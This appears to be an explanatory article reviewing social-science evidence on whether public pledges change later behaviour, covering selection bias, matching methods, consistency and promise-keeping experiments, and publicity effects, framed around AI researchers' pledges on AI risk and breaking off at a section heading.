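# Do public pledges change later behavior? The social-science evidence and what it predicts for AI researchers' pledges

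## What a public pledge is and how to tell whether it worked

A public pledge is a promise people make openly about their own future conduct. Its signatories may promise to give away a tenth of their income, abstain from sex until marriage, fill in a form truthfully or refuse to do certain kinds of research. Most pledges are not legally binding, and many are not monitored. Churches, schools, charities and campaign groups still collect them because they believe that people who sign will behave differently from people who don't. Social scientists can test that belief, but doing so is difficult because signatories are rarely a random sample of the population.

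Campaigners and colleagues ask AI researchers to sign statements about AI risk that nobody enforces. If signing changes what researchers do years later, when a job offer or a deadline gives them a reason to break the pledge, then collecting signatures is a low-effort safeguard. If it doesn't, the signatures may still help identify who was already inclined to be careful, but collecting more of them won't make anyone more careful.

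### Pledges, petitions, oaths and money at stake

A homeowner might make a public pledge by signing a card that promises less lawn watering, then putting up a yard sign so the neighbors know. UF/IFAS Extension, the University of Florida's outreach service, lists such cards and signs, along with bumper stickers, among the ways to get people to change their habits.

A petition is a public statement that asks others, usually governments or companies, to act. UK Parliament's *How petitions work* gives the rules for petitions on its website: each must call for a specific action from the Government or the House of Commons, 10,000 signatures earn a response from the government, and at 100,000 Parliament considers a debate. A petition may succeed or fail, but its signatories haven't promised to do anything themselves. Someone who signs a petition to ban lawn sprinklers can keep using their own without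 breaking their word. Some public statements both ask others to act and make promises about the signatories' own conduct, so each sentence has to be classified by whose conduct it is about.

An essay in The Immanent Frame ranks oaths and vows as the most serious kind of promise, which people usually make in public and with some ceremony. In US federal courts, for example, Justia's *Rule 603* (2012) requires witnesses to swear or affirm that they will testify truthfully, in a form "designed to impress that duty on the witness's conscience". Breaking such an oath can also be a crime. In England and Wales, under the section of the statute headed *Perjury*, a sworn witness who knowingly lies about something material faces a maximum sentence of seven years. Other oaths have no such penalty. *The biomedical engineer’s pledge* describes the Physician's Pledge, the modern descendant of the Hippocratic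 Oath, as a brief, non-binding declaration that doctors make at graduation. Because labels like "oath" and "pledge" are used loosely, what a text commits people to and what happens if they break it are better guides than its title.

A typical public pledge has no test of whether the person kept it and no financial penalty for breaking it. Commitment contracts add the penalty, and some also add a test. On the website stickK, a user sets a goal and an amount of money to lose for missing it. According to stickK's *FAQ*, the minimum is $5 per reporting period, and the user can choose to have the money go to a friend, a foe, a charity, or an "anti-charity" whose views the user opposes. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) designed a stricter contract for smokers, who paid into a savings account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. Those who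 failed forfeited the money to charity.

A public pledge also often lacks a specific recipient, because it is made to the world at large. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) explains that a promise creates a voluntary duty, owed only to the person who received the promise. If Ann promises Bob a lift home, Bob can complain if she doesn't turn up, and he can also release her from the promise. Thomas Hobbes, whom the encyclopedia quotes, thought that even promises between two people would fail without a power to punish, since "the bonds of words are too weak to bridle mens ambition". That is partly a claim about how people behave, so evidence can bear on it.

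### Adherence and the pledge effect

Suppose 100 people sign a pledge and a year later 60 of them are doing what they promised. Adherence, the share of signatories who do what they promised over a stated period, is 60%. The pledge effect is the difference between what signatories did and what they would have done without signing. Researchers can't observe what signatories would have done, so they estimate it from similar people who didn't sign. If 55 out of 100 such people are doing the same thing, the estimated pledge effect is 60 minus 55, or 5 percentage points.

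A pledge can have low adherence but a large effect, or high adherence but no effect. If a pledge asks for something very hard, only 20 in 100 signatories might comply, compared with 5 in 100 similar non-signatories. Adherence would then be a third as high as in the first example, but the effect would be three times as large. A pledge to keep doing what signatories already do could have 95% adherence and no effect.

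Adherence is the right measure for predicting whether a particular signatory will comply, because the person's reasons for complying don't matter for that purpose. Someone deciding whether to spend a year collecting signatures needs to know the pledge's effect. It is easy to quote adherence as evidence of that effect, but the number of a charity's or campaign's members who kept their promise doesn't show whether the promise changed what they did.

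Suppose compliance is scored as 1 and non-compliance as 0. Y(1) is a person's score after signing, and Y(0) is the score that same person would have had without signing. The effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0), and the pledge effect is the average of this difference over all signatories. As Stuart (2010) points out in *Matching Methods for Causal Inference*, nobody can observe both quantities for one person. Each signatory's Y(0) is missing, and every study of pledges is an attempt to estimate it. Even a good estimate gives only the net effect. An effect of 5 points could mean that, of every 100 signatories, the pledge led five more to comply, or that it led eight to comply and three not to.

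### Why signatories look better than they should

People who didn't sign a pledge are a poor guide to how signers would have behaved without it, because people already inclined to a behavior tend to be the ones who pledge it. This problem is called selection. Teenagers who take virginity pledges, for instance, tend to be more religious beforehand, and Rosenbaum notes in *Patient Teenagers?* that religious teenagers might well have delayed sex even without a pledge. Medicine has the same problem. People who take their preventive drugs faithfully also tend to look after themselves in other ways, and *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked* warns that this "healthy user" bias makes the drugs look better than they are.

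The 60-against-55 example can show how large the distortion might be. Suppose everyone is either keen or indifferent, and that 70% of keen people and 20% of indifferent people would comply without a pledge. Keen people sign more readily, so they make up 70 of the 100 signatories but only 20 of every 100 non-signatories.

| Group of 100 people | Keen | Indifferent | Number who comply |
|---|---|---|---|
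| Signatories | 70 | 30 | 60 |
| The same people, had they not signed | 70 | 30 | 55 |
| Ordinary non-signatories | 20 | 80 | 30 |
| Non-signatories chosen to resemble signatories | 70 | 30 | 55 |

Anyone who compared signatories with ordinary non-signatories would find a gap of 30 points and might credit the pledge with all of it. But the gap has two parts:

60 − 30 = (60 − 55) + (55 − 30) = 5 + 25

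The 5 is the effect of the pledge, and the 25 is selection, which would be there even if nobody had signed a pledge.

### Two ways to remove selection

In a randomized trial, researchers assign the pledge at random, so both groups have roughly the same proportions of keen and indifferent people. Stuart notes that the groups then differ only randomly, even on traits the researchers didn't measure.

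Researchers can't force anyone to sign, however, so they randomize the invitation instead, as Giné and colleagues did when they offered their savings account to some smokers and not to others. It is then safest to compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't, because dropping the people who refused would reintroduce selection bias. But including them dilutes the measured effect. If 20 of 100 invited people sign, and signing makes those 20 people 5 percentage points more likely to comply, compliance in the whole invited group rises by only 1 point. The result also may not apply to people who seek out a pledge, since they may differ from people who sign because a researcher asked them to.

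Often no trial exists, and one may never exist for a pledge that people take once and live with for decades. The fallback is a matched comparison, which compares signatories with non-signatories who were similar before the pledge. The researcher decides which traits must be similar, finds one or more matches for each signatory, checks that the two groups resemble each other, and only then looks at how they behaved. Stuart insists on this order because a researcher who can see the outcomes while choosing matches can, even unintentionally, choose ones that give the result they want.

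It is hard to find pairs of people who match exactly, even on a few characteristics. Stuart cites a 1947 study that started with groups of 671 and 523 people and found only 23 pairs who matched on six characteristics. Modern studies usually use a propensity score instead, which for a pledge would be each person's estimated probability of signing, given everything known about them beforehand. Two people with the same score may still differ, but groups with the same spread of scores should be similar on average. Uprety, Ogini and Wingate (2026), in *An Introductory Tutorial on Propensity Score Matching in RStudio*, give the common rule of thumb that after matching, the groups' averages on each characteristic should differ by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much individuals vary.

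### What matching leaves behind

Matching directly adjusts only for traits that somebody measured. In the table above, the matched group gives the right answer because the researcher could tell keen people from indifferent ones. If the survey had recorded only age and sex, and keenness was unrelated to either, the 30-point gap would have remained after matching. Stuart reports that methods relying on a few convenient facts such as demographics generally do badly. Matching on a measured trait such as church attendance does help somewhat with unmeasured traits, because it also roughly matches people on whatever goes with church attendance.

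Resolve is an especially hard trait to match on in studies of pledges. Suppose someone decides in March to start giving money away and signs a giving pledge in April. A survey from the previous year will have missed the decision, and one from the following year can't be used for matching because the pledge itself may have changed the answers. The matched non-signatory therefore resembles the signatory before the decision, and the comparison mixes the effect of deciding with the effect of signing. So a matched comparison that finds a pledge effect is weaker evidence than one that finds none, at least where the hidden differences all favor the signatories.

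Researchers can check for remaining differences of this kind. A placebo test looks for an "effect" on something the pledge couldn't have changed, such as behavior before anyone signed. If signatories already differ there, the matching has failed. A sensitivity analysis calculates how strong a hidden difference would have to be to explain away the whole result. *Notes on Causation, Comparison, and Regression* (2023) treats this as the way to deal with unobserved traits after matching.

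Economists have long argued about how far to trust a comparison that passes. In 1986 Robert LaLonde took a job-training program that already had a randomized trial, replaced the trial's control group with people from national surveys, and mostly failed to recover the trial's answer by statistical adjustment. Selection ran in the opposite direction from selection into pledges, since the male trainees had earned about $3,000 on average in 1975 and the men in the two main survey samples about $14,000 and $19,000. Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, reexamined the case using better tools developed over the following four decades and concluded that such methods can sometimes reproduce a trial's result. They also found that various modern methods roughly agreed on LaLonde's data even though placebo tests still pointed to hidden differences, so agreement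 between methods is not much reassurance.

Neither matching nor randomizing deals with spillover, because both assume that one person's signature doesn't affect anyone else's behavior. But pledges are made public partly so that others will follow. If the signatories' friends start to comply as well, the comparison figure rises from 55 towards 60 and the pledge looks less effective than it was.

### Reading the numbers

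An effect size measures how big a difference is, either in plain units such as percentage points or relative to how much people vary. Cohen's d, a common relative measure, divides the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation. By the convention Rosenbaum uses, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The 5-point effect is a d of about 0.1.

A confidence interval, usually set at 95%, is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. When the comparison is 60 in 100 against 55 in 100, the interval runs from about −9 to +19 points, so a study of that size can't show whether the pledge helped, did nothing or did harm. A study would need roughly 1,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 5 points.

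Self-report error is the gap between what people say they did and what they did. It is worse than usual for pledges because a signatory who admits to lapsing also admits to breaking a promise. If 40 of 100 signatories lapse and five of those 40 say they kept the pledge, their false reports alone add 5 points to the pledge's apparent effect.

Non-response bias arises when people who answer a survey differ from those who don't. Suppose 60 of 100 people kept a pledge and 40 broke it. If 40 of those who kept it reply, but only 10 of those who broke it do, the survey will show 80% adherence instead of 60%.

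Preregistration means researchers file their hypothesis and planned analysis before they see the data, which stops them from trying twenty outcomes and reporting only the one that came out well. Replication means repeating a study with new participants, and preferably a different research team, to see whether it gives the same result.

Publication bias is the tendency for positive results to be published while null results are not. At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about one in forty trials of a pledge that has no effect will show a significant benefit by chance. If that is the trial a journal publishes, readers will think the pledge works.

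## Consistency pressure: why a stated commitment might bind its maker

A pledge can change behavior years later only if having signed it still matters to the signatory when keeping it becomes inconvenient. People who run pledge campaigns mostly rely on consistency pressure, the felt need to act in line with what one has already said or done. Isenberg and Brauer (2014) attribute this pressure to a desire to stay consistent with one's values, behavior and self-image, and with the image one presents to others. Psychologists and economists explain that desire in several ways, and their explanations predict different behavior when circumstances change, as they will over the life of a long pledge.

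### Four explanations

A doctor pledges to take no gifts from drug companies. Three years later, a company offers her a free trip to a conference that her hospital no longer pays for.

Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance (1957) holds that people feel an unpleasant tension when their thoughts clash, and look for a way to end it. A doctor who has promised to refuse gifts but is about to accept a conference trip can end the tension by turning down the trip. But she can also decide that the pledge was never very important, that a conference isn't really a gift, or that the hospital's budget left her no choice. So a pledge should bind tightly when signatories have no excuse for breaking it, but a change in circumstances can weaken it by giving them one. In 1959, Festinger and James Carlsmith gave students either $1 or $20 to tell someone that a dull task was enjoyable. The students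 who got $1 later rated the task more highly, presumably because $20 was enough to excuse the lie and $1 wasn't.

Daryl Bem argued in the 1960s that the theory didn't need the discomfort. According to his self-perception theory, people work out what they believe partly by watching what they do, much as an outsider would. The doctor notices that she signed, sees no bribe or threat to explain it, and concludes that she is the kind of doctor who refuses gifts. But her signature is only one piece of evidence. Her view of herself will be firmer than when she signed if she has since turned down a dozen free lunches, but the signature won't count for much if she has eaten them.

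Many economists prefer the simpler idea that people value keeping their word for its own sake. This is the only one of the four explanations under which people should readily keep a promise after changing their minds. Even if the doctor now thinks free trips are harmless, she still has a reason to refuse this one. However, if keeping her word is worth $500 to her, she will turn down a $400 trip but accept a $4,000 one.

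Guilt aversion is the idea that people dislike letting others down. On this account, a promise matters because it raises other people's expectations. If the doctor's patients and colleagues have forgotten her pledge, or assume that nobody keeps such pledges, she has little to feel guilty about.

### From a small yes to a larger one

In 1955 Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard tested whether people stick to a judgment more firmly once they have written it down. Students judged the lengths of lines, and on some trials they saw the same wrong answer, apparently from three other people. Before seeing those answers, some students wrote their own on a sheet that they signed and expected to hand in. Others wrote it on a sheet that they would throw away, or on a toy pad whose surface wipes clean. When answering anonymously, students who wrote nothing went along with the wrong majority about 25% of the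 time, compared with 16% for those who used the toy pad and 6% for those who used either kind of paper. Writing the answer on paper greatly reduced conformity, but signing it and expecting to hand it in reduced it no further.

In 1966, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser studied favors rather than judgments. They phoned women in Palo Alto, California, and asked some of them a few questions about household soaps. Three days later they called to ask whether five or six men could come into the woman's home for two hours and list everything in her cupboards. Of the women who had answered the soap questions, 53% agreed, compared with 22% of those who had received no earlier call. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door effect.

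Another group in that experiment more closely resembled people who sign a pledge. These women agreed to answer the soap questions, but the caller never asked them. Only 33% of them later agreed to the home visit. With 36 women in each group, chance could easily explain the gap between 33% and 22%. Doing the small favor seems to have mattered more than promising to do it.

Freedman and Fraser's second experiment had a stronger result. They asked people to put a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign in their front yards, and 17% of those they hadn't approached before agreed. Among people who had agreed two weeks earlier to display a tiny sign about safe driving, 76% agreed. Even among those who had only signed a petition to keep California beautiful, about 47% agreed. This fits Bem's theory well, since signing an unrelated petition could still lead people to see themselves as public-spirited.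 But the researchers counted how many people agreed to the large sign, and agreeing is much easier than living with it.

### When the price goes up

In 1978, Robert Cialdini and colleagues tested whether people would keep an agreement after its terms changed, which neither of those experiments did. They borrowed a car salesman's trick called the low-ball, in which the salesman agrees on a price with the customer and then claims to discover that the car will cost $500 more. In their first experiment, they asked students to take part in a study and told some of them about its 7 a.m. start only after they had agreed. Of the 34 students in that group, 18 turned up, compared with 7 of the 29 who were told the hour at the outset.

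*The low-ball compliance procedure* (Burger and Caputo, 2015) combined 19 low-ball experiments. 53.7% of people complied after a low-ball, compared with 32.6% of people who heard the full terms from the start. Publication bias has probably inflated this 21-point gap, because the paper covered only published articles. It also added up participants across studies, which hides big differences between the experiments. In one, the low-ball raised compliance from 4% to 75%, and in another, compliance fell from 73% to 60%.

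The size of the price increase seems to explain some of the failures. One team asked people to give $2 to the American Cancer Society, and 26.3% did. Others agreed to a smaller amount before being asked for the rest. When the total rose from $1.50 to $2, 40.5% paid it. When it rose from $1 to $2, 18.9% did, and when it rose from 50 cents, only 10.8% did. Burger and Caputo found five comparisons in which the final cost was at least 50% above the original. In these, 27.6% of people complied after a low-ball and 35.5% without one, so the early agreement didn't increase compliance and may have reduced it. The numbers are small, and Burger and Caputo suggest that people may resent what looks like a trick or judge the new price against the old one. A signatory whose pledge becomes harder to keep because the world has changed has nobody to resent, but may still compare the new demands with the original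 ones.

Cialdini's team rejected dissonance and self-perception as explanations of the low-ball and concluded that people become committed to the action itself. Jerry Burger and Richard Petty offered a different explanation in 1981, after finding that the effect shrank or vanished when someone else announced the higher price. Their participants seem to have felt they owed something to the person they had said yes to.

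### Active, public, effortful and freely chosen

Cialdini later listed consistency among six principles that salespeople, fundraisers and other professional persuaders use. In his account, a commitment binds best if it is active, public, effortful and freely chosen. The evidence for these four conditions is uneven, though pledge designers often treat them as a recipe.

There is fairly good evidence that a commitment binds people more when it involves doing something. In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, students resisted the majority better after writing their answers down. In Freedman and Fraser's, women who had answered questions about soap were more likely to comply with a later, larger request than women who had only agreed to answer them.

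The evidence on publicity is mixed. In the 1955 study, signing and handing in an answer had no further effect. But in two low-ball experiments from 2003, the requester interrupted some people before they could say yes aloud. Burger and Caputo report that these people were significantly less likely to accept the less favorable terms that followed. That could be because saying yes aloud commits people more deeply, or because they don't want to look unreliable to someone who heard them.

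Free choice mattered in the 1978 experiments, where the low-ball worked only on people who believed they could refuse the original request. Effort is the hardest condition to assess. In the best-known experiment, by Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills in 1959, women who went through an embarrassing initiation to join a dull discussion group liked the group more. But the experiment measured how much they liked the group, not whether they kept a promise to it. In Freedman and Fraser's experiment, the women who answered questions made more effort than those who only agreed to answer them, but they were also more active, so the experiment can't separate the effects of effort and activity. Typing one's name into a web form is public and freely chosen, but it takes almost no effort.

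### Promises with money at stake

Economists study promises by giving people a cash reason to break them. In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) put students in Santa Barbara into anonymous pairs. Player A could opt out, in which case both got $5, or trust player B. If A trusted B, B could either take $14 and leave A with nothing, or roll a die. Rolling always gave B $10, and it gave A $12 unless the die came up 1, in which case A got nothing. Keeping a promise to roll therefore cost B $4, and an A who got nothing couldn't tell whether B had taken the $14 or rolled a 1.

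When B players couldn't send a message, 44% chose to roll. When they could first write A a note, 67% did. In a version where opting out paid each player $7, the figures were 25% and 49%. Messages from A to B didn't help. Across both versions, 79% of the B players who promised to roll did so, compared with 33% of those who could have promised but didn't. That 46-point gap could partly reflect selection, since players who already intended to roll may have been more likely to promise. It is safer to compare all the B players who could write with all those who couldn't, which gives 57% against 34%. Only about half of those who could write made a promise. If the chance to write made no difference to the others, promising raised the rolling rate by about 43 points among those who promised.

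That is a large effect for a note to a stranger. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* describes a repeat of the experiment with stricter, double-blind anonymity, to rule out worry about what an onlooker would think. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the original. But the economists Ismayilov and Potters argue that promises don't make people trustworthy, and that cooperative people are more likely to send them. That could explain the gap between those who promised and those who didn't, but not why B players rolled more often when they could send a message.

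Charness and Dufwenberg explained their result by guilt aversion, and their model is simple enough to work through. Let τ be B's estimate of how likely A thought B was to roll. Rolling is worth $10 to A on average, so B thinks A expects 10τ dollars, and taking the $14 lets A down by that much. Let γ be how much each dollar of A's disappointment bothers B. Then taking the money is worth 14 − 10γτ to B, while rolling is worth 10, and B rolls if

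γτ > 0.4.

Someone with a γ of 0.6 would roll if she thought A was 80% confident in her, because 0.6 × 0.8 is 0.48. At 50% confidence the product is 0.30, and she would take the money. On this account, a promise works by raising τ. On average, the B players who rolled thought A expected more of them. But a person who intends to keep her word will naturally assume that others expect her to, so the correlation doesn't show that the belief caused them to roll.

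Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated the effect of a promise from the effect of the expectation it creates. He let 192 students in Jena, Germany, chat in pairs, and most promised each other to roll. The computer then picked one person in each pair to make the same $14-or-roll choice, this time in euros. It gave half of these deciders a new partner, whose earlier chat they could read. Only the deciders knew about the switch, so a new partner who had received a promise still expected the decider to keep it.

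| Share of deciders who rolled | Original partner | New partner who had received a promise | New partner who had received none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had promised to roll | 73% | 54% | 52% |
| Had not promised | 52% | 54% | 56% |

If people only wanted to avoid disappointing others, the 73% and the 54% in the top row should be about the same, because both sets of partners had received a promise and the deciders believed they were about equally hopeful. Vanberg concluded that people care about keeping their own word. The table also suggests that they care about keeping it to the person they gave it to. Deciders with a new partner behaved as though they had made no promise, much as Burger and Petty's participants felt less bound when someone new made the second request. A public pledge has no particular recipient, so this obligation might be weak from the start.

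But the result depends on the kind of conversation. Economists in Rome later ran the partner switch with 226 students in Charness and Dufwenberg's original game, where only B could write. Promisors rolled 74% of the time for the person they had promised, 70% for a new partner who had received a promise from somebody else, and 59% for a new partner who had received none. Chance could explain the difference between the first two figures. Promisors' choices therefore depended on what their partner had been led to expect, regardless of who had made the promise. One plausible reason for the different result is that Vanberg's students could strike a deal, each promising because the other did, while the students in Rome could only make an announcement. Most public pledges are announcements, so the experiment in Rome is probably the better guide to them. Whether signatories keep a pledge would then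 depend on whether other people still expect them to.

People can keep a promise both because they made it and because they don't want to disappoint others. *Promises, expectations, and social cooperation* reports an experiment with written scenarios in which participants felt bound by a promise even if nobody was relying on it. They also disliked disappointing expectations when they had promised nothing, and disliked it most when their own promise had created those expectations.

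Promises may also have more effect when people write them in their own words. When Charness and Dufwenberg later replaced the free-form notes with a ready-made promise that B could send or withhold, the promise affected neither what A expected nor how often B rolled. Campaigns nearly always write the pledge for their signatories, so the large effect found in 2006 may not carry over to campaign pledges.

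In all these games, the facts stayed the same between the promise and the decision. *Promise keeping and reliance damage* (Sengupta and Vanberg, 2022) tested what happens when the promiser learns something new in between. Ann gave up a sure payment to trust Bob, without knowing whether it would have been €3 or €7. Bob found out which before deciding whether to treat her fairly. When Ann was going to find out as well, Bobs who had promised to be fair kept their word 44% of the time if she had given up €3 and 60% of the time if she had given up €7. When she was never going to find out, the rates were 76% and 71%, which is not a significant difference. Sengupta and Vanberg think that Bob wants to spare Ann the regret of having trusted him, but this doesn't explain why Bobs kept their promises more often overall when she would never find out. Still, the experiment suggests that people will treat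 a promise as more binding if they discover that breaking it would hurt someone more than they had thought.

### How the classic findings have held up

The foot-in-the-door effect, in which agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a larger one, has shrunk since 1966 and isn't dependable. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* reports that meta-analyses, which pool many experiments, tend to find small effects, and that nobody has reproduced one as large as Freedman and Fraser's. It also reports a direct replication of the original experiment. In 2003 the tactic worked in Ukraine but not in Poland. By 2013, according to a summary by the consultant Chou, it worked in neither country. Compliance also fell over the decade. People may have grown warier of requests from strangers, in which case the method could be out of date even if the psychology is sound.

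The standard experiment in dissonance theory, called induced compliance, gets people to write an argument for something they oppose and then measures whether their opinion has changed. The theory's usual version predicts that opinions will change more if people feel they chose to write the argument, since they can't blame anyone else for it. In 1983 Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper found a very large effect of this kind, a Cohen's d of 2.40, with ten people in each group.

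Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated that experiment with changes in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. They preregistered the main analyses and recruited 4,898 students, of whom 3,822 entered the main comparison. Most of the students who argued against their own opinion wrote in favor of higher tuition fees. Some were told that writing the essay was completely up to them and signed a form acknowledging this, while others were just instructed to write it. A comparison group wrote about other university policies.

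On a nine-point scale of support for the unpopular policy, students given a choice about writing the argument averaged 2.60, and those simply instructed to write it averaged 2.66. Any benefit from free choice must therefore be tiny (d = −0.03, confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04). Writing the argument did shift opinion, since both groups were more favorable than the comparison group, which averaged 2.14. The difference between the students given a choice and the comparison group was d = 0.26.

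Defenders of dissonance theory can point to that shift. Festinger originally wrote about inconsistency, and other researchers later added the emphasis on choice. The students who argued against their own view also reported more discomfort, which dissonance theory predicts and Bem's theory doesn't. The instruction may not have fully removed the sense of choice, since students who received it rated their freedom to refuse at 4.4 out of 9, against 6.5 for those who were told it was up to them.

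Other details of the replication fit the theory less well. Among the students who had a choice, those who felt more uncomfortable ended up less favorable to the policy, so there is no sign that they changed their minds to relieve the discomfort. They may just have been persuaded by their own arguments, as Vaidis and colleagues acknowledge. Replying to commentaries on the replication, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) wrote in *When replication fails* that the older literature has pervasive weaknesses, including samples too small to detect realistic effects, and that substantial concerns about the method remain.

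This does limited damage to the case for pledges, because people who sign a pledge usually agree with it. They would feel any dissonance later, when tempted to break it, and induced compliance experiments don't test that. The experiments do weaken the case for the "freely chosen" condition, at least for changing what people believe.

*Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) also casts doubt on dissonance theory's most famous illustration. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described a group led by Dorothy Martin, who had predicted a great flood in 1954 and promised that flying saucers would rescue her followers. Neither came, and the book relates that the group held on to its beliefs and began looking for converts. For decades this was a textbook example of people who had committed themselves too publicly to back down. After going back to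 the historical record, Kelly argues that Martin recanted, the group dissolved and the attempts to win converts stopped.

The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, a news report on Kelly's paper, notes that not everyone thinks his arguments completely overturn the theory. They don't have to, because a single group without a comparison group was never strong evidence for it. But if Kelly is right, the people in the best-known story about how public commitment lasts gave up once the facts contradicted them.

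### Minutes, weeks and years

All of these experiments were short. Deutsch and Gerard's students had to stand by their answers for a few minutes. The promise games lasted about an hour, and Vaidis and colleagues measured opinions as soon as the students had finished writing. Freedman and Fraser waited longer than most, three days in one experiment and two weeks in another. A pledge to give away a tenth of one's income for life, or never to work on a certain technology, has to last hundreds of times as long.

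Some of these accounts explain long-term commitment better than others. Dolinski points out that self-perception theory assumes nothing relevant happens between the first request and the second. In two studies, he found that people normally face several requests a day, granting some and refusing others. At three a day, that is about a thousand a year, and people learn something about themselves from each answer. A signature from ten years ago would need regular reinforcement to stand out. Guilt aversion would also weaken if the people who once expected the signatory to keep the pledge moved away or lost interest. A wish to keep one's word need not fade in this way, but these laboratory studies didn't test promises that had to be kept for more than an afternoon.

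The participants also had the same jobs, incomes and opinions when the researchers tested them as when they made their commitment. Ten years into a pledge, a signatory may have a mortgage, a different employer and new views about whether the pledge was wise. The low-ball experiments come closest to testing such changes in circumstances because they raise the price after people have agreed. In those experiments, agreeing early no longer made people more likely to accept once the price had risen by half or more.

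## What an audience adds to a private promise

The pressure to be consistent can lead people to keep even a promise that nobody else knows about. Campaigns publish signatories' names because they expect an audience to make people more likely to keep their promises. To test this, researchers have to compare people who make the same promise in private and in public, or in front of different audiences. Few experiments do so, and their results conflict on whether publicity helps.

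### Reputation, monitoring and early praise

Suppose the doctor who pledged to refuse gifts from drug companies has her name on a public list. If she takes the free conference trip and her colleagues hear about it, they may think less of her than if she had never signed. That risk to her reputation should make her more likely to keep the pledge, provided she expects them to find out and cares what they think.

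Her colleagues can also help without judging her. Someone who has seen the list might ask how the pledge is going, or mention it when a sales representative calls. Such reminders and monitoring should make her more likely to refuse gifts, but only while people keep paying attention.

Praise could have the opposite effect if it comes too early. Suppose her colleagues congratulate her on her integrity the day she signs. If she signed partly to be seen as an ethical doctor, she already has that recognition and has less reason to turn down the trip.

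An audience could have all of these effects at once, so when a study finds no difference between public and private promises, a benefit and a harm may be canceling each other out.

### Energy savings in the local paper

The best-known evidence that publicity helps comes from experiments on household energy in the 1970s. *Commitment and Energy Conservation* (Pallak, Cook and Sullivan, 1980) reports on 212 homeowners, ten of whom refused to take part. The researchers told one randomly chosen group they would publicize its members' names and results, promised a second group anonymity, and left a third alone. Gas and electricity use then rose more slowly in the first group than in either of the others, and the difference persisted.

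In the earliest of these experiments, which Pallak and Cummings published in 1976, the promised newspaper publicity never appeared, so no reader could have praised those households or reminded them to turn down the heating. If the publicity made the difference, it did so because people expected it, which suggests they were concerned about their reputations.

Shippee and Gregory (1982), in *Public Commitment and Energy Conservation*, tested a program that a city could run, since a city can't promise publicity and then withhold it. They recruited 23 small firms in Jackson, Michigan, including florists, bakeries and hardware stores, and gave them all energy-saving advice and an audit. Full-page newspaper ads headlined "Jackson Thanks You" then named some of the firms. Similar ads named others and printed how much energy each had saved, and the rest got no ads. Compared with the same months of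 the previous year, weather-adjusted gas use fell 30% in the names-only group, rose 1% in the group whose ads included savings, and rose 15% in the group without ads. Changes in electricity use didn't differ significantly between the groups.

Shippee and Gregory had expected the ads with savings figures to work best. Many owners in that group said that they felt trapped, or that they had stopped trying when their first attempts failed. These owners also gave higher estimates of their savings than the names-only owners, although the gas records showed that they had saved less.

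But the results come from only 16 firms. The researchers had to drop seven others, mostly because the utility records also covered the owner's home. With five or six firms in each group, one bakery with a new oven could change its group's average a lot. A free full-page ad is also a valuable gift to a small shop, and some owners may have saved gas to return the favor.

### Public goals and watched progress

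Far more experiments have studied goals. Like a pledge, a goal specifies what a person will do, although in most of these experiments someone else chose it. Epton and colleagues (2017), in *Unique Effects of Goal Setting on Behavior Change*, pooled 384 randomized comparisons from 141 papers and found that setting a goal had an average effect of d = 0.34. They could classify how private the goal was in 255 comparisons, and in 58 of these it was public. Public goals had a larger effect, by about 0.41.

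This is weaker evidence for publicity than it looks, because the experiments randomized whether people had a goal, but most didn't randomize whether the goal was public. Studies with public goals may also differ in other ways. Goals had larger effects when people set them as a group, face to face or at work, where an audience is more likely. Epton and colleagues tested these features one at a time, so they couldn't separate the effect of publicity from the rest. Nearly half of the comparisons involved mental tasks such as mazes, and the average follow-up was about two weeks.

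In the same data, goals worked better when somebody else monitored the behavior or its results (22 comparisons). In another 21 comparisons, people put their goal in a written contract that somebody witnessed, and they did no better than the control group (d = 0.11, confidence interval −0.09 to 0.30). Similarly, Deutsch and Gerard's students resisted the majority no more firmly when they expected to hand in their answers. *Does Monitoring Goal Progress Promote Goal Attainment?*, a separate meta-analysis of experiments on tracking one's own progress, found larger benefits when people reported their results or made them public. Both meta-analyses suggest that it helps more to have people watch the results than to have them witness the promise.

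### Likes, initials and an imagined audience

Many campaigns now collect pledges online, where signing can take a single click. Chou, Hsu and Hernon (2020), in *From slacktivism to activism*, asked 93 students to pledge support for behavioral research on a laptop. Some clicked a "Like" button, some typed their initials and some wrote their name with the cursor. The researchers then invited them to suggest ways to recruit people for studies. Students who had written their name offered 1.8 suggestions on average, compared with 1.0 for those who typed initials and 0.8 for those who clicked "Like". More than half of all the students offered none.

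Chou and colleagues suspected that people feel less accountable for an online pledge, so they designed one that would bring an audience to mind. At the start of a semester, 140 student volunteers pledged to attend their shifts and complete the work. A third pledged by clicking "Like", a third by typing their initials, and the others by typing their own initials and those of someone "extremely important" who had helped make them who they were. Eight quit. Over three months, the rest worked an average of 7.3 hours in the "Like" group, 8.1 in the initials group and 9.1 in the group that added someone else's initials.

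After adjusting for age, sex, experience and volunteering program, Chou and colleagues found that adding the second set of initials made a significant difference. The raw averages are less convincing because, with about 44 people in each group and a standard deviation of about five hours, the confidence interval for the 1.8-hour gap between the highest and lowest groups runs from roughly −0.4 to 4.0 hours, which includes zero. Every volunteer signed a pledge of some kind, so the experiment can't show whether pledging itself increased volunteering.

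The audience in this experiment was imaginary, since nobody told the important person about the pledge. A follow-up with 329 online workers suggests that it matters whom signatories imagine. Those who dedicated a pledge about child hunger to someone important listed an average of 3.3 steps they would take to help. Those who used only their own initials listed 2.7, and those who added the initials of whoever came to mind listed 2.4. However, listing more steps doesn't show that people would take them.

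### When recognition replaces the work

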